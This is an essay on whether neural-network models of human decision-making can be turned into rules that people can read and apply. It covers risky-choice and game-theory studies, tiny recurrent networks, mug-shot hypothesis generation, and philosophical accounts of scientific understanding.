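The mixture of theories model has two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight. It also has two probability weighting curves, one that leaves probabilities as stated and one that raises small ones. Two more networks take both gambles as input and set how much of each curve to use. If one gamble is dominated, the model uses none of these curves or networks and predicts a fixed choice rate.

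Neural prospect theory was 2.48 percentage points less accurate than the unconstrained network, and the mixture recovered 1.82 of those points, or about 73% of the gap. On squared error, the mixture did slightly better than the unconstrained network. After fine-tuning to each person, the mixture also predicted individuals better than prospect theory did, with an average squared error of 0.058 against 0.063.

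Anyone can see what the four curves do, but it is hard to know which to use. Suppose someone must choose between $2 for sure and an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume one utility curve takes all payoffs at face value and the other doubles losses.

- With the first curve, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5.
- With the second, it is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 0.

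If the selecting network puts 70% of the weight on the first curve, the gamble is worth 3.5, and the model predicts that most people will gamble. If it puts 10% there, the gamble is worth 0.5, and the model predicts that most people will take the $2. A reader who knows both curves but not the weights can say only that the gamble is worth between 0 and 5.

Peterson and colleagues found that the best predictors of which utility curve is selected were the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and how much the payoffs vary. For the weighting curve, they were the smallest payoff and the number of losses. The choice of utility curve mattered most, and a version whose selecting networks saw only the payoffs performed about as well. These predictors don't amount to a rule, because the main article doesn't state how large the largest payoff has to be or how to combine it with the others.

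Three of the researchers, Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, later summarized the model in one sentence of *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (2024) as a modified prospect theory in which loss aversion and probability weighting depend on context. This is accurate, but someone who had read only that sentence could not choose between 3.5 and 0.5 in the example.

### When a readable version is hard to find

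Reichman and colleagues argue that replacing a selecting network with a short checklist can be impossible in practice, even with substantial computing power and even when a good predictor is easy to find.

One example is someone who decides whether to buy a car from yes-or-no features, such as whether it is electric and whether it is white. Suppose the buyer's real rule is a checklist, and the buyer says yes if the car has enough of the features on it. A researcher who only wants to predict the buyer can give each feature any weight, such as 0.37 or −1.2, and standard methods quickly find weights that fit all the past decisions. A researcher who wants to recover the checklist has to fit those decisions with weights that are all 0 or 1. This problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly as the number of features grows.

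The theorem is about the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that any particular network lacks a readable version. The difficulty of finding one also depends heavily on the number of features. With 20 features, a computer can try all of the roughly one million possible sets of relevant features, but with 60 there are more than a billion billion. Peterson and colleagues name only four features as the best predictors of which curves the mixture uses, so searching for a short rule there would be manageable, and the greater risk is that no short rule would be accurate enough.

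### Using a network to find a theory's errors

Comparing a theory with a network, as Peterson and colleagues did, can also help researchers improve the theory. Agrawal and colleagues introduced this method in 2020 as scientific regret minimization. As Skirzyński and colleagues summarize it, researchers fit a simple model, compare its predictions with those of a much more complex one, and revise the simple model until the two converge. The simple model then serves as the description of what people do.

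Choice rates from small groups are noisy, so comparing a theory directly with the data, rather than with a network's predictions, can make a correct theory look wrong. Suppose a theory predicts that 70% of people will take an option, and only 8 of 16 do. If the theory is exactly right, a result that low or lower still happens about 7% of the time. Across 10,000 such problems, chance alone would produce more than 700 apparent failures. A network trained on thousands of problems averages out much of this noise, so if it also predicts about 50%, the theory is more likely to be missing something.

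Someone still has to look through the failures and think of a reason for them. In 2025 Binz and colleagues did this for a task in which people compared options with several attributes. Their complex model, Centaur, was a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, proposed a readable strategy. The researchers then inspected the choices that Centaur predicted and the strategy missed, and replaced the strategy's either-or rule with a weighted average. The revised model fit people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

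This method moves some of what Centaur has learned about one task into a model that people can read, but it doesn't describe Centaur itself. The new model will also lack any pattern that Centaur missed. Matching Centaur's accuracy doesn't show that a person can apply the new model, and program search leaves the same uncertainty.

### Networks small enough to draw

A researcher can also keep the network small from the start. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, studied tasks in which an animal or a person chooses repeatedly and learns from rewards. Their networks' only memory between rounds was the state of a few units. Networks with one to four units predicted the animals' choices about as well as larger networks did, and better than over 30 hand-made models.

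A one-unit network remembers a single number, so its behavior fits on one graph. With two options, that number can be written as

L = ln(chance of choosing the first option / chance of choosing the second)

An animal that picks the first option 80% of the time has L = ln 4, or about 1.39, and one with no preference has L = 0. The graph plots L against its change after each round, with one curve for each of the four combinations of choice (first or second option) and outcome (reward or no reward).

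On the graph for one monkey, unrewarded choices moved L toward 0, as in a standard learning model. But the curves were bent rather than straight like the model's, which means the monkey's speed of learning depended on how strong its preference already was. None of the hand-made models had this feature.

A two-unit network led to a more surprising rule. In many learning models, the value of a chosen option moves toward zero when the choice goes unrewarded. In this network, it moved toward the value of the other option, so an unrewarded choice could raise the value of the worse option. For example, suppose the monkey chooses an option worth 0.2 over one worth 0.6 and gets no reward. If the value moves a fifth of the way, the usual rule lowers it to 0.16, while the new rule raises it to 0.28.

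Ji-An and colleagues tested this one-sentence rule by adding it to a hand-made model. The new version predicted the monkey's choices better than a version with the usual rule, and nearly as well as the two-unit network. This is good evidence that the rule contains most of what the network had learned that the older model lacked. The test also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how clear the rule is.

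Human choices were harder to describe. The researchers used three existing datasets with 918 to 1,961 participants, each of whom had played 150 to 200 rounds. A small network usually needs 500 to 3,000 rounds from one person before it beats the hand-made models, so the researchers trained one large network on everybody and used its predictions to train a small network for each person. The best of these small networks had 5 to 20 units, too many to draw.

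To interpret the human results, Ji-An and colleagues used networks with three or four units and summarized them with linear regressions. They found, for example, that in a game with four options, a reward for one option sometimes lowered the value of the others. Adding such effects to the hand-made models improved them. However, these findings describe smaller networks than the ones that predicted people best, so they may leave out whatever the larger networks' extra units had learned.

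### Letting a theory's settings vary

In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) started from a theory and used neural networks only to adjust it. They studied games in which two players each choose between two options and the payoffs depend on both choices. They recorded 93,460 decisions by 4,900 people in 2,416 games, without telling players how any game had turned out.

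In their basic model, a player estimates what the opponent will do, works out the expected utility (EU) of each option, and then chooses with some noise:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η × [EU(A) − EU(B)]))

A higher η means a more consistent player. If option A is better by 2 units, a player with η = 1 picks it 88% of the time, and a player with η = 0.2 picks it only 60% of the time.

Earlier models used the same η for every game. Zhu and colleagues used a neural network to set η for each game, along with a second number for how noisy the player expects the opponent to be. They measured success as completeness, where 0% is the accuracy of random guessing and 100% is the accuracy of an unconstrained network.

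| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium (both players are fully rational) | 24% |
| One step of reasoning about the opponent, with noise and risk aversion the same in every game | 82% |
| Two steps of reasoning, with networks setting both kinds of noise for each game | 96% |
| Networks also setting the number of steps | 97% |

The 96% model closes 14 points of the 18-point gap between the fixed model and the unconstrained network, or about 78%, which is similar to the 73% that the mixture of theories recovered. This model has the same limitation as the mixture, because it still contains the networks that set the noise.

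Zhu and colleagues went further than the 2021 study in explaining what the neural networks had learned. They used a regression that keeps only the most useful predictors to find which features of a game were associated with noisier choices. These included how many steps of reasoning the game's solution requires, how hard the trade-offs between options are, how large and varied the payoffs are, and how unequal they are between the players. They combined the features into a complexity index that anyone can calculate from the payoffs.

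They then tested the index on 500 new games with new people, who also reported how unsure they were of each decision. People took longer over games that the index rated as more complex (r = 0.23) and felt less sure of their choices (r = 0.24). These correlations support the claim that the network had learned something about difficulty, but they are small. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The 96% figure is for the model with its networks in place, so it doesn't measure how well the index would do on its own.

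### Asking other people to name what a network has learned

In all of these studies, the researchers themselves put the discovered rule into words. They knew the theories well and may have seen familiar ideas because they were looking for them. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, compare this to an inkblot test, in which people see their own ideas in the picture. They therefore asked people outside the research team to name what their network had learned.

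The network predicted whether judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would jail a defendant before trial from the mug shot alone. The face carried between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable information about judges' decisions, depending on the measure. Gender, age, race, skin tone, four traits from earlier psychology research and ordinary people's guesses together explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions.

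Two real faces differ in many ways, most of them unrelated to the prediction. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore used a second network, which generates realistic faces, to alter a face gradually until the predicted chance of jail changed. The original and altered faces looked alike except in the features that changed the prediction. In one pair, the predicted chance rose from 13% to 41%.

They first tried the method on a network that predicts age, where they knew the answer. People picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair color.

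For the jail predictions, 54 people each saw 50 pairs of faces. They guessed which face had the higher predicted chance of jail and learned after each guess whether they were right. They began close to chance but reached 67% accuracy after 30 pairs. When asked at the end to describe the differences they had seen, nearly 40% mentioned how well-groomed the person was. When people instead guessed the judge's decision from pairs of real mug shots, they scored only 51.4% even after practice.

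To check that name, Ludwig and Mullainathan had 343 other people rate 32,881 mug shots for grooming. Each standard deviation of better grooming went with a predicted chance of jail that was 1.7 percentage points lower. They then repeated the process with pairs that differed as little as possible in grooming. This time about 22% of descriptions mentioned a fuller or heavier face, which also went with a lower predicted chance of jail.

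Both features predicted judges' actual decisions, and neither was obvious beforehand. When Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide, race was the only aspect of appearance anyone mentioned.

This is the fullest test of an articulation in any of these studies, because different people found the pattern, named it and measured it. But nobody gave the words "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced" to new people and asked them to predict the network's output. The people who reached 67% had learned from examples with feedback.

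In the published figures, grooming explains 2.5% of the variation in the network's predictions, and the two features together explain 6%. If the ratings and predictions are roughly normally distributed, someone who always picked the less well-groomed of two random faces would match the network about 55% of the time, and using both features would raise this to about 58%. These estimates use ratings averaged over about 11 people. Individual ratings of grooming agreed only weakly (r = 0.14), so one person using their own judgment would probably do worse.

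Adding every known feature raises the total explained to 27%, and gender accounts for most of that. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that the process could continue, with each round adding another named feature. But it can only find features that people already have words for, and they acknowledge that it could not produce an entirely new concept.

### How to test an articulation

These studies suggest a test that could show whether a written account of a choice network is any good. It would use people who have never seen the network, and its diagnostic items would be choice problems on which the network departs from the old theory. The steps are:

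1. Write the articulation, with a limit on its length, before choosing the test items.
2. Pick problems on which the network and prospect theory predict different majorities, and add an equal number on which they agree.
3. Divide new people into four groups. One receives no material, one a usable version of prospect theory, one a set of examples with the network's predictions, and one the articulation. Give everyone the same study time and a calculator.
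4. Ask which option the network predicts most people will take, and score the answers against the network's output.

There should be enough test items. Two models can differ in accuracy only where they predict different majorities, so a difference of 2.48 percentage points means that they disagree on at least 2.48% of problems. That is at least 240 or so of the 9,831 problems that Peterson and colleagues analyzed. Each prediction should come from a network that was not trained on that problem.

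To detect people who simply reverse their first guess, the test includes items on which the models agree. When the models agree on half the items and disagree on the other half, someone who always follows or always contradicts prospect theory scores 50%.

Researchers could give a fifth group a false version of the articulation, with the two utility curves swapped. If this group did as well as the group given the true version, the text's content could not be the reason it helped.

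The published description of the mixture of theories would probably do poorly on this test. Readers learn from it that losses sometimes count for more, depending on the payoffs, but not when. A version with a definite condition would do better. Suppose the rule were to use the loss-averse curve only if one of the gambles can lose more than $15. In the earlier choice between $2 and an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10, the largest loss is $10, so a reader would use the first curve, value the gamble at 5, and predict that most people gamble.

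A rule like this would lose some of the network's accuracy. To measure how much, a researcher can replace the selecting networks with the written rule and score the model again on held-out choices. If its preference accuracy fell from 84.15% to 83.5%, the rule would have kept about two-thirds of the mixture's advantage over neural prospect theory. Ji-An and colleagues used this check when they put their sentence back into a hand-made model. The test with people then measures how much of the rule a reader can use. A rule that fails the first test needs to be more accurate, and one that fails the second needs to be easier to use.

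Researchers could also adapt the altered-faces method to choice problems. They would make the smallest change to a pair of gambles that reverses the network's prediction, then ask people to describe what changed. Ludwig and Mullainathan expect their method to add only modest value where the variables already have clear meanings, as payoffs and probabilities do. But people might notice combinations of payoffs that theorists have not thought to test.

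### Patterns that belong to the dataset

A stated rule could pass the simulatability test and still mislead theorists if the network had learned something peculiar to its data. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024) found evidence of this in choices13k, a dataset that Bourgin and colleagues collected online. It compared choices13k with an earlier dataset from laboratories at two Israeli universities, where 446 people made choices on 150 problems. When one gamble was clearly better than the other, the online choices were consistently closer to an even split.

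The study's explanation is that online participants chose more noisily. The test of this added a model of noise to a network trained on the laboratory data. The combination predicted choices13k better than any other model not trained on that dataset. So at least part of the difference between networks trained on the two datasets seems to come from how carefully people were choosing, not from how they value gambles.

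This matters for the mixture of theories, which has a separate part for dominated gambles. Suppose that 20% of participants click at random and everyone else avoids the dominated gamble. Then 10% of people will choose it, whatever the payoffs. A model that always predicts 10% will fit well, and someone could learn that rule in a few seconds. But the rule would describe inattention on a website, and a theorist who took it as a fact about risky choice would wrongly expect it to hold for careful participants too.

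Peterson and colleagues replicated their main findings on 1,000 new problems with new participants. The replication makes it unlikely that the findings were due to chance in one sample, but if the new participants were equally inattentive, the same noise would appear again.

The choice of problems also affects what a network learns. The weighting curve in neural prospect theory raised small probabilities much less than prospect theory usually does, and Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to their wider range of problems. The mixture, which could vary the curve by problem, produced a curve closer to the classic shape. The size of the effect in a written account therefore depends on the problems the network was trained on as well as on the people who answered them. Before teaching a rule drawn from choices13k, a researcher should check that it also improves predictions for the laboratory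 data.

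## Is being able to predict a rule's outputs the same as understanding it?

Predicting a rule's outputs is good evidence of understanding the rule, but it isn't the same thing. A person can look up a choice rule's outputs in a table without knowing where the table came from. Someone else can know exactly how a rule works and still need a computer to work out its predictions. A person can also score very well on a simulation test without knowing whether the rule accurately describes people's behavior.

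### Understanding as an ability

Philosophers widely agree that someone can have a correct explanation without understanding it. For example, a student might memorize the prospect theory formula but be unable to use it. The student seems to lack an ability, and if understanding is partly an ability, it makes sense to test it by asking people to do something.

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks argued in 2005 that scientists understand a phenomenon through a theory that is intelligible to them. De Regt's 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculation, as quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. One of de Regt and Dieks's examples is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. A physicist can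 see without calculating the new pressure that heating a gas in a container raises its pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder.

As the review points out, the criterion gives only a sufficient condition. Scientists who can't see a theory's consequences in this way might still find it intelligible in another, so failing such a test doesn't prove they lack understanding.

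Alison Hills argued in 2016 that understanding why something is true takes more than correctly believing the reason. A person must also have the connection between reason and result under their control, meaning that they can explain it, draw the conclusion from the reason, and do the same in similar cases.

Woodward (1997) argued that a good explanation shows both that an outcome was to be expected and how it would have differed under other conditions. One of Woodward's examples is the electric field around a long charged wire. The formula shows that doubling the distance from the wire halves the field, which answers one "what if things had been different" question.

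Each account requires a different kind of test item. The table uses the earlier prospect theory rule and the running example of a choice between a 50% chance of $20 and $9 for sure, where the rule favors the $9.

| Account | What a person must be able to do | Matching item | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Regt and Dieks | See general consequences without exact calculation | The gamble becomes a 10% chance of $100. Does it gain or lose appeal under the rule? | It gains, because the rule gives small chances extra weight |
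| Hills | Explain a result and reason the same way in similar cases | Why does the rule favor the $9? What if both amounts double? | It counts the 50% as about 42% and values $20 at less than twice $10. Doubling both amounts changes nothing, because both values grow by the same factor |
| Woodward | Say how the outcome depends on the conditions | How low must the sure amount go before the rule favors the gamble? | Below about $7.46 |

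The test item that matches Woodward's account is the original form of counterfactual simulation, in which the participant has to find a change to the input that would change the output. Ordinary forward simulation matches the three accounts less well. A participant can answer "Which option does the rule favor?" without explaining anything or comparing the case with other conditions. If the participant has the formula and a calculator, the question mainly tests exact calculation, which de Regt and Dieks say a scientist doesn't need for understanding.

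### The clerk with a table

Suppose a clerk has the table of cutoffs calculated earlier from the prospect theory formula. For a 50% chance of winning, the clerk divides the prize by the sure amount and chooses the gamble if the result is more than 2.68. With this method, the clerk gets every forward item right for the chances the table covers. The clerk can also answer the item about the $7.46 by dividing $20 by 2.68. But nobody has told the clerk about utility curves or decision weights, and the clerk doesn't know why the cutoff is 2.68 and not 2.

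Whether this is a failure of understanding depends on what the discovered rule is. If the rule is the table, the clerk knows all of it but lacks an explanation of why people would behave that way. If the rule is the formula, the clerk knows only some of its consequences.

People can also learn to predict a model through exposure. Popowski and colleagues' participants predicted the outputs of ranking algorithms after practicing on examples, without reading a rule. Someone who saw 200 choice problems with a choice rule's outputs might likewise learn to predict the rule without being able to explain a single prediction. Hills would not count this as understanding why, and De Regt probably wouldn't either. *Scientific understanding* (De Regt, 2015) identifies understanding with the skill of using a theory to generate predictions, and a person who has only got used to the outputs isn't using a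 theory.

Defenders of the test can reply that these people would fail harder items. The clerk's table covers changes to the gamble, so the items should change something the table takes for granted. Here are three that could go in a test:

- **Change a part of the rule.** Suppose people valued the second $10 as much as the first. Would the cutoffs rise or fall? They would fall, because large prizes would become more attractive. For a 50% chance, the cutoff would drop from 2.68 to 2.38. Someone who knows what the utility curve does can give the direction without calculating, but the clerk can only guess.
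- **Move to a new domain.** Tell participants that losses work like gains in reverse, then ask whether the rule predicts that people will pay $12 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $100. The loss is 8.3 times the payment and the cutoff for a 10% chance is 6.75, so a clerk who follows the table says "gamble". The right answer is that people pay. The extra weight on small chances makes the possible loss seem worse, just as it makes a possible prize seem better.
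- **Ask where the rule will fail.** The invented rule, under which 70% of people take any sure amount worth at least a third of the prize, ignores the chance of winning. Someone who has grasped this can say that it will go wrong when the gamble is nearly certain to pay.

The item about failure requires some knowledge of people as well as of the rule, so being able to simulate the rule isn't enough to satisfy it. In the experiments with apartment prices, people who could see a model's weights predicted its outputs best but were worse at correcting its most obvious mistake.

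In principle, a clerk with a big enough table could pass any finite test, including this one, but in practice the table soon becomes too big to use. For choices between two gambles with two payoffs each, it would need 3,125 entries, even with the four payoffs reduced to three ratios and only five values for each ratio and each of the two probabilities. A person who has studied for half an hour, has no notes and still answers varied new items correctly is almost certainly using something much more compact. The limits on human memory make some short rules hard to use, but they help here because they keep people from memorizing the clerk's table.

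That argument is about evidence and leaves open what understanding consists of. In *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, Newman objects that existing accounts describe how to recognize that someone understands, but not how a person gets from an explanation to understanding. A simulation test has the same limitation, as does Michie's strictest criterion, which tests only whether people perform better. But a researcher can use a simulation test to find out whether a particular group has understood a rule without settling what understanding consists of.

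### Same outputs, different mechanisms

Two rules can also give the same outputs in different ways. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* illustrates this with two programs for computing factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. One program counts down from 4 to 1, storing each number, and then multiplies them on the way back up. The other keeps a running product (1, 2, 6, 24). Anyone who perfectly predicts one program's outputs also predicts the other's, so the predictions can't show which program that person has in mind.

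Sullivan thinks this often doesn't matter. A climate scientist whose model needs factorials can use either program without knowing which one it is. It would matter to someone who wanted to stop the calculation partway and inspect it, since only the running product shows how far the program has got.

For rules about choice, the equivalent difference is often what a psychologist wants to know. With a discount of 0.5, the program discussed earlier, which weighs four reviewers' recommendations of two phones, always favors the same phone as Take the Best. But someone using Take the Best can stop at the first reviewer who distinguishes between the phones, while someone adding up weighted recommendations has to read all four.

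Items about which phone the rule favors can't distinguish between these two mechanisms. The researcher has to ask about something else, such as how many reviews people will open or how long they will take. A model that outputs only choices doesn't contain this information, so a person could understand the model completely and still not know which mechanism is at work in people's heads.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters to explanation in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* treats accounts based on mechanisms separately from interventionist accounts, such as Woodward's. But Woodward's account can still distinguish the two phone strategies, because a researcher could ask what people would choose if they ran out of time after the first review.

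### Knowing a rule without being able to predict it

A person can also understand a rule and still fail the test. A physicist can write down Newton's equations for three stars that orbit one another but can't work out mentally where the stars will be in a hundred years. The equations aren't simulatable by Lipton's strict definition, but it would be odd to conclude that the physicist doesn't understand them.

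A cellular automaton is an even clearer case. It is a row of black and white cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. For one of them, called Rule 110, the whole rule is:

*A cell is black in the next row if it or its right-hand neighbor is black now, unless the cell and both its neighbors are all black.*

Starting from a single black cell, the first six rows are:

```
· · · · · ■
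· · · · ■ ■
· · · ■ ■ ■
· · ■ ■ · ■
· ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
■ ■ · · · ■
```

Anyone who can follow the sentence can work out the next row in under a minute. Getting to row 1,000 takes about half a million cell-by-cell decisions, or nearly six days at one per second. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting its exact behavior takes at least as much work as running it. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can, so no general method can predict, for every starting row, what the automaton will eventually do.

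A person can know everything about this rule and still be unable to predict its long-run behavior, so such prediction can't be necessary for understanding a rule. It may be necessary for understanding the pattern that the rule produces. A test of a rule about learning should also distinguish the two. Predicting the next choice from the current state tests understanding of the rule, while predicting the hundredth choice also tests whether there is a shortcut that avoids working out every choice in between.

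One reply is to allow tools. The physicist would then pass, but so would the clerk if participants can run the whole rule on a computer. A fairer test would let participants run the rule on other cases beforehand, but not on the test items. Working this way can produce real knowledge even when nobody can follow the computation. De Regt cites Johannes Lenhard's argument that simulations in nanoscience, though opaque, let scientists control phenomena, an ability Lenhard calls pragmatic understanding.

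Another reply is to test qualitative predictions, as de Regt and Dieks's criterion suggests. Sullivan's main example, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, shows how this could work. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbors are of the other kind, and this continues until no coin moves. A coin with eight neighbors stays if three are of its own kind and moves if only two are. The board ends up segregated, even though any coin would stay where it was in a local minority of this size.

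A person can understand this result without predicting where a particular coin will end up. A good test question would ask whether the board will segregate. Many newcomers would probably expect such mild preferences to leave the board mixed, so the question would help distinguish people who understand the rule from those who don't. But the result is famous, and anyone who has heard of it can repeat it, so the researcher should ask about a variation that participants haven't seen.

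Qualitative items are possible even for some irreducible systems. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that some automata whose detailed behavior has no shortcut follow a simpler, predictable rule when blocks of cells are treated as single cells. A discovered rule may not have a coarse version like this, and if it does, that version may not cover what a theorist cares about.

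Understanding could also belong to a group. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, distinguishes individuals, collaborative teams and AI systems as possible answers to who understands. Software engineers already divide work this way and, as Sullivan notes, build systems in modules so that each person can rely on the others' parts without knowing how those parts work. A researcher could give a discovered program to a laboratory group that includes a statistician, a programmer and a psychologist, and compare the group's predictions with those of a similar group that had only the data.

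Testing people as a group seems reasonable for long programs, but a high score might not show that the group understood the rule. The programmer could mechanically run the rule while the others wrote down the answers. Asking each member to explain their part, and then asking the group about a change that affects several parts, would help to show whether they understood how the parts work together.

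### Understanding a rule that is wrong about people

The philosophers' accounts of understanding are mostly about phenomena, such as gases and electric fields, whereas a simulation test scores answers against the rule. This difference matters only when the rule is false, because the same what-if question can then have two answers. Suppose the choice is between $9 for sure and a gamble on $20, and the chance of winning rises from 50% to 90%. Under the invented rule the choice stays the same, so that is the correct answer in a counterfactual simulation test. But if an experimenter actually raised the chance, many people would switch to the gamble. Woodward's questions are about what would happen in the experiment, so someone who simulates this rule perfectly could get them wrong.

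De Regt argues that understanding doesn't require a true theory, because scientists often gain understanding from idealized or even fictional models. Prospect theory is plausibly such a model. Few people would claim that anyone raises dollar amounts to the power 0.88 in their head, yet a psychologist can use the theory to see why the same person might buy both a lottery ticket and insurance. But De Regt still expects a theory to fit the evidence, and the invented rule doesn't, because it ignores the chance of winning. So although the rule is intelligible, using it gives little understanding of how people choose.

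### Sullivan's argument about the link

A person may be able to understand a rule without understanding people. Sullivan argues that the reverse is also possible, and that scientists can understand people through a model they don't understand. On this view, the main limit on understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and the model's opacity matters much less.

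Schelling's model is about as transparent as a model can be, but at first it explained very little about real cities. It showed how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. There was no evidence that preferences actually caused segregation until years later, when researchers tested the idea and found limited support. If all real segregation had turned out to come from institutional racism, the model would have been just as clear but explained none of it.

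Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- **Skin cancer.** One network classifies photographs of moles, and its developers reported that it did better than dermatologists. Doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the link is strong, at least for the mostly white patients in the training data.
- **Future disease.** Another predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that doctors screen for diabetes so routinely that having had the test reveals little. This suggests that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and not only on causes of disease.
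- **Sexual orientation.** A third guessed from five dating-site photographs which of two people was gay. It scored 91% for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both faces and orientation, but the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones.

Sullivan concludes that the networks provide different amounts of understanding because their links differ, since their opacity doesn't.

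The comparison makes a good case that the link matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't, because opacity is the same in all three. To show that opacity doesn't matter, Sullivan relies on weaker analogies with factorials and Schelling's checkerboard. Anyone can say in one line what a factorial program computes, even without knowing how the program does it. Schelling chose the rule for moving coins and could describe it in a sentence, whereas nobody chose the function a trained network computes, and usually nobody can state it.

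Sullivan accepts that scientists need some high-level knowledge of a network and thinks they can get it from knowing how they trained the network and from heat maps showing which parts of a picture the network relies on. But a heat map describes the network's response to only one picture, and Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some methods produce similar maps even after the network's weights are randomized.

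A more serious difficulty is that opacity and link uncertainty are hard to separate. To decide whether a network has learned causes or accidental correlations, researchers need some idea of what it has learned. The objection to the network that guessed orientation depends on knowing that it used grooming. Likewise, researchers could worry about the pneumonia model described earlier only because they knew it assigned lower risk to patients with asthma. Researchers therefore often find out whether the link is sound by learning about the model. Sullivan's later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), also gives transparency a larger role when mistakes would have serious consequences.

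Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects to the idea of the link itself. Jensen argues that a network trained on real data, unlike a toy model such as Schelling's, already has an empirical connection to the world, but researchers don't know the causal mechanism behind the patterns the network has found. Jensen calls this lack of knowledge "mechanism uncertainty" and suggests treating such networks as phenomenological models, which describe regularities accurately without explaining them. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to other critics, agrees that machine learning starts from data, whereas traditional modeling starts from a theory or hypothesis.

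Jensen's description fits networks trained on choices between gambles better than Sullivan's does. Researchers who study these choices set the payoffs and probabilities, so they can be fairly confident that changing these would change people's choices. The builders of the disease network had no such assurance about medical records. But the gamble researchers may still not know why the choices change. A person could learn to predict exactly how many people choose a dominated gamble, and a researcher could find the part of the network that outputs that number, without either learning whether those people misjudged the gamble or just clicked at random. To find out, someone has to collect different data, for instance by testing whether the mistakes disappear when people have more reason to pay attention.
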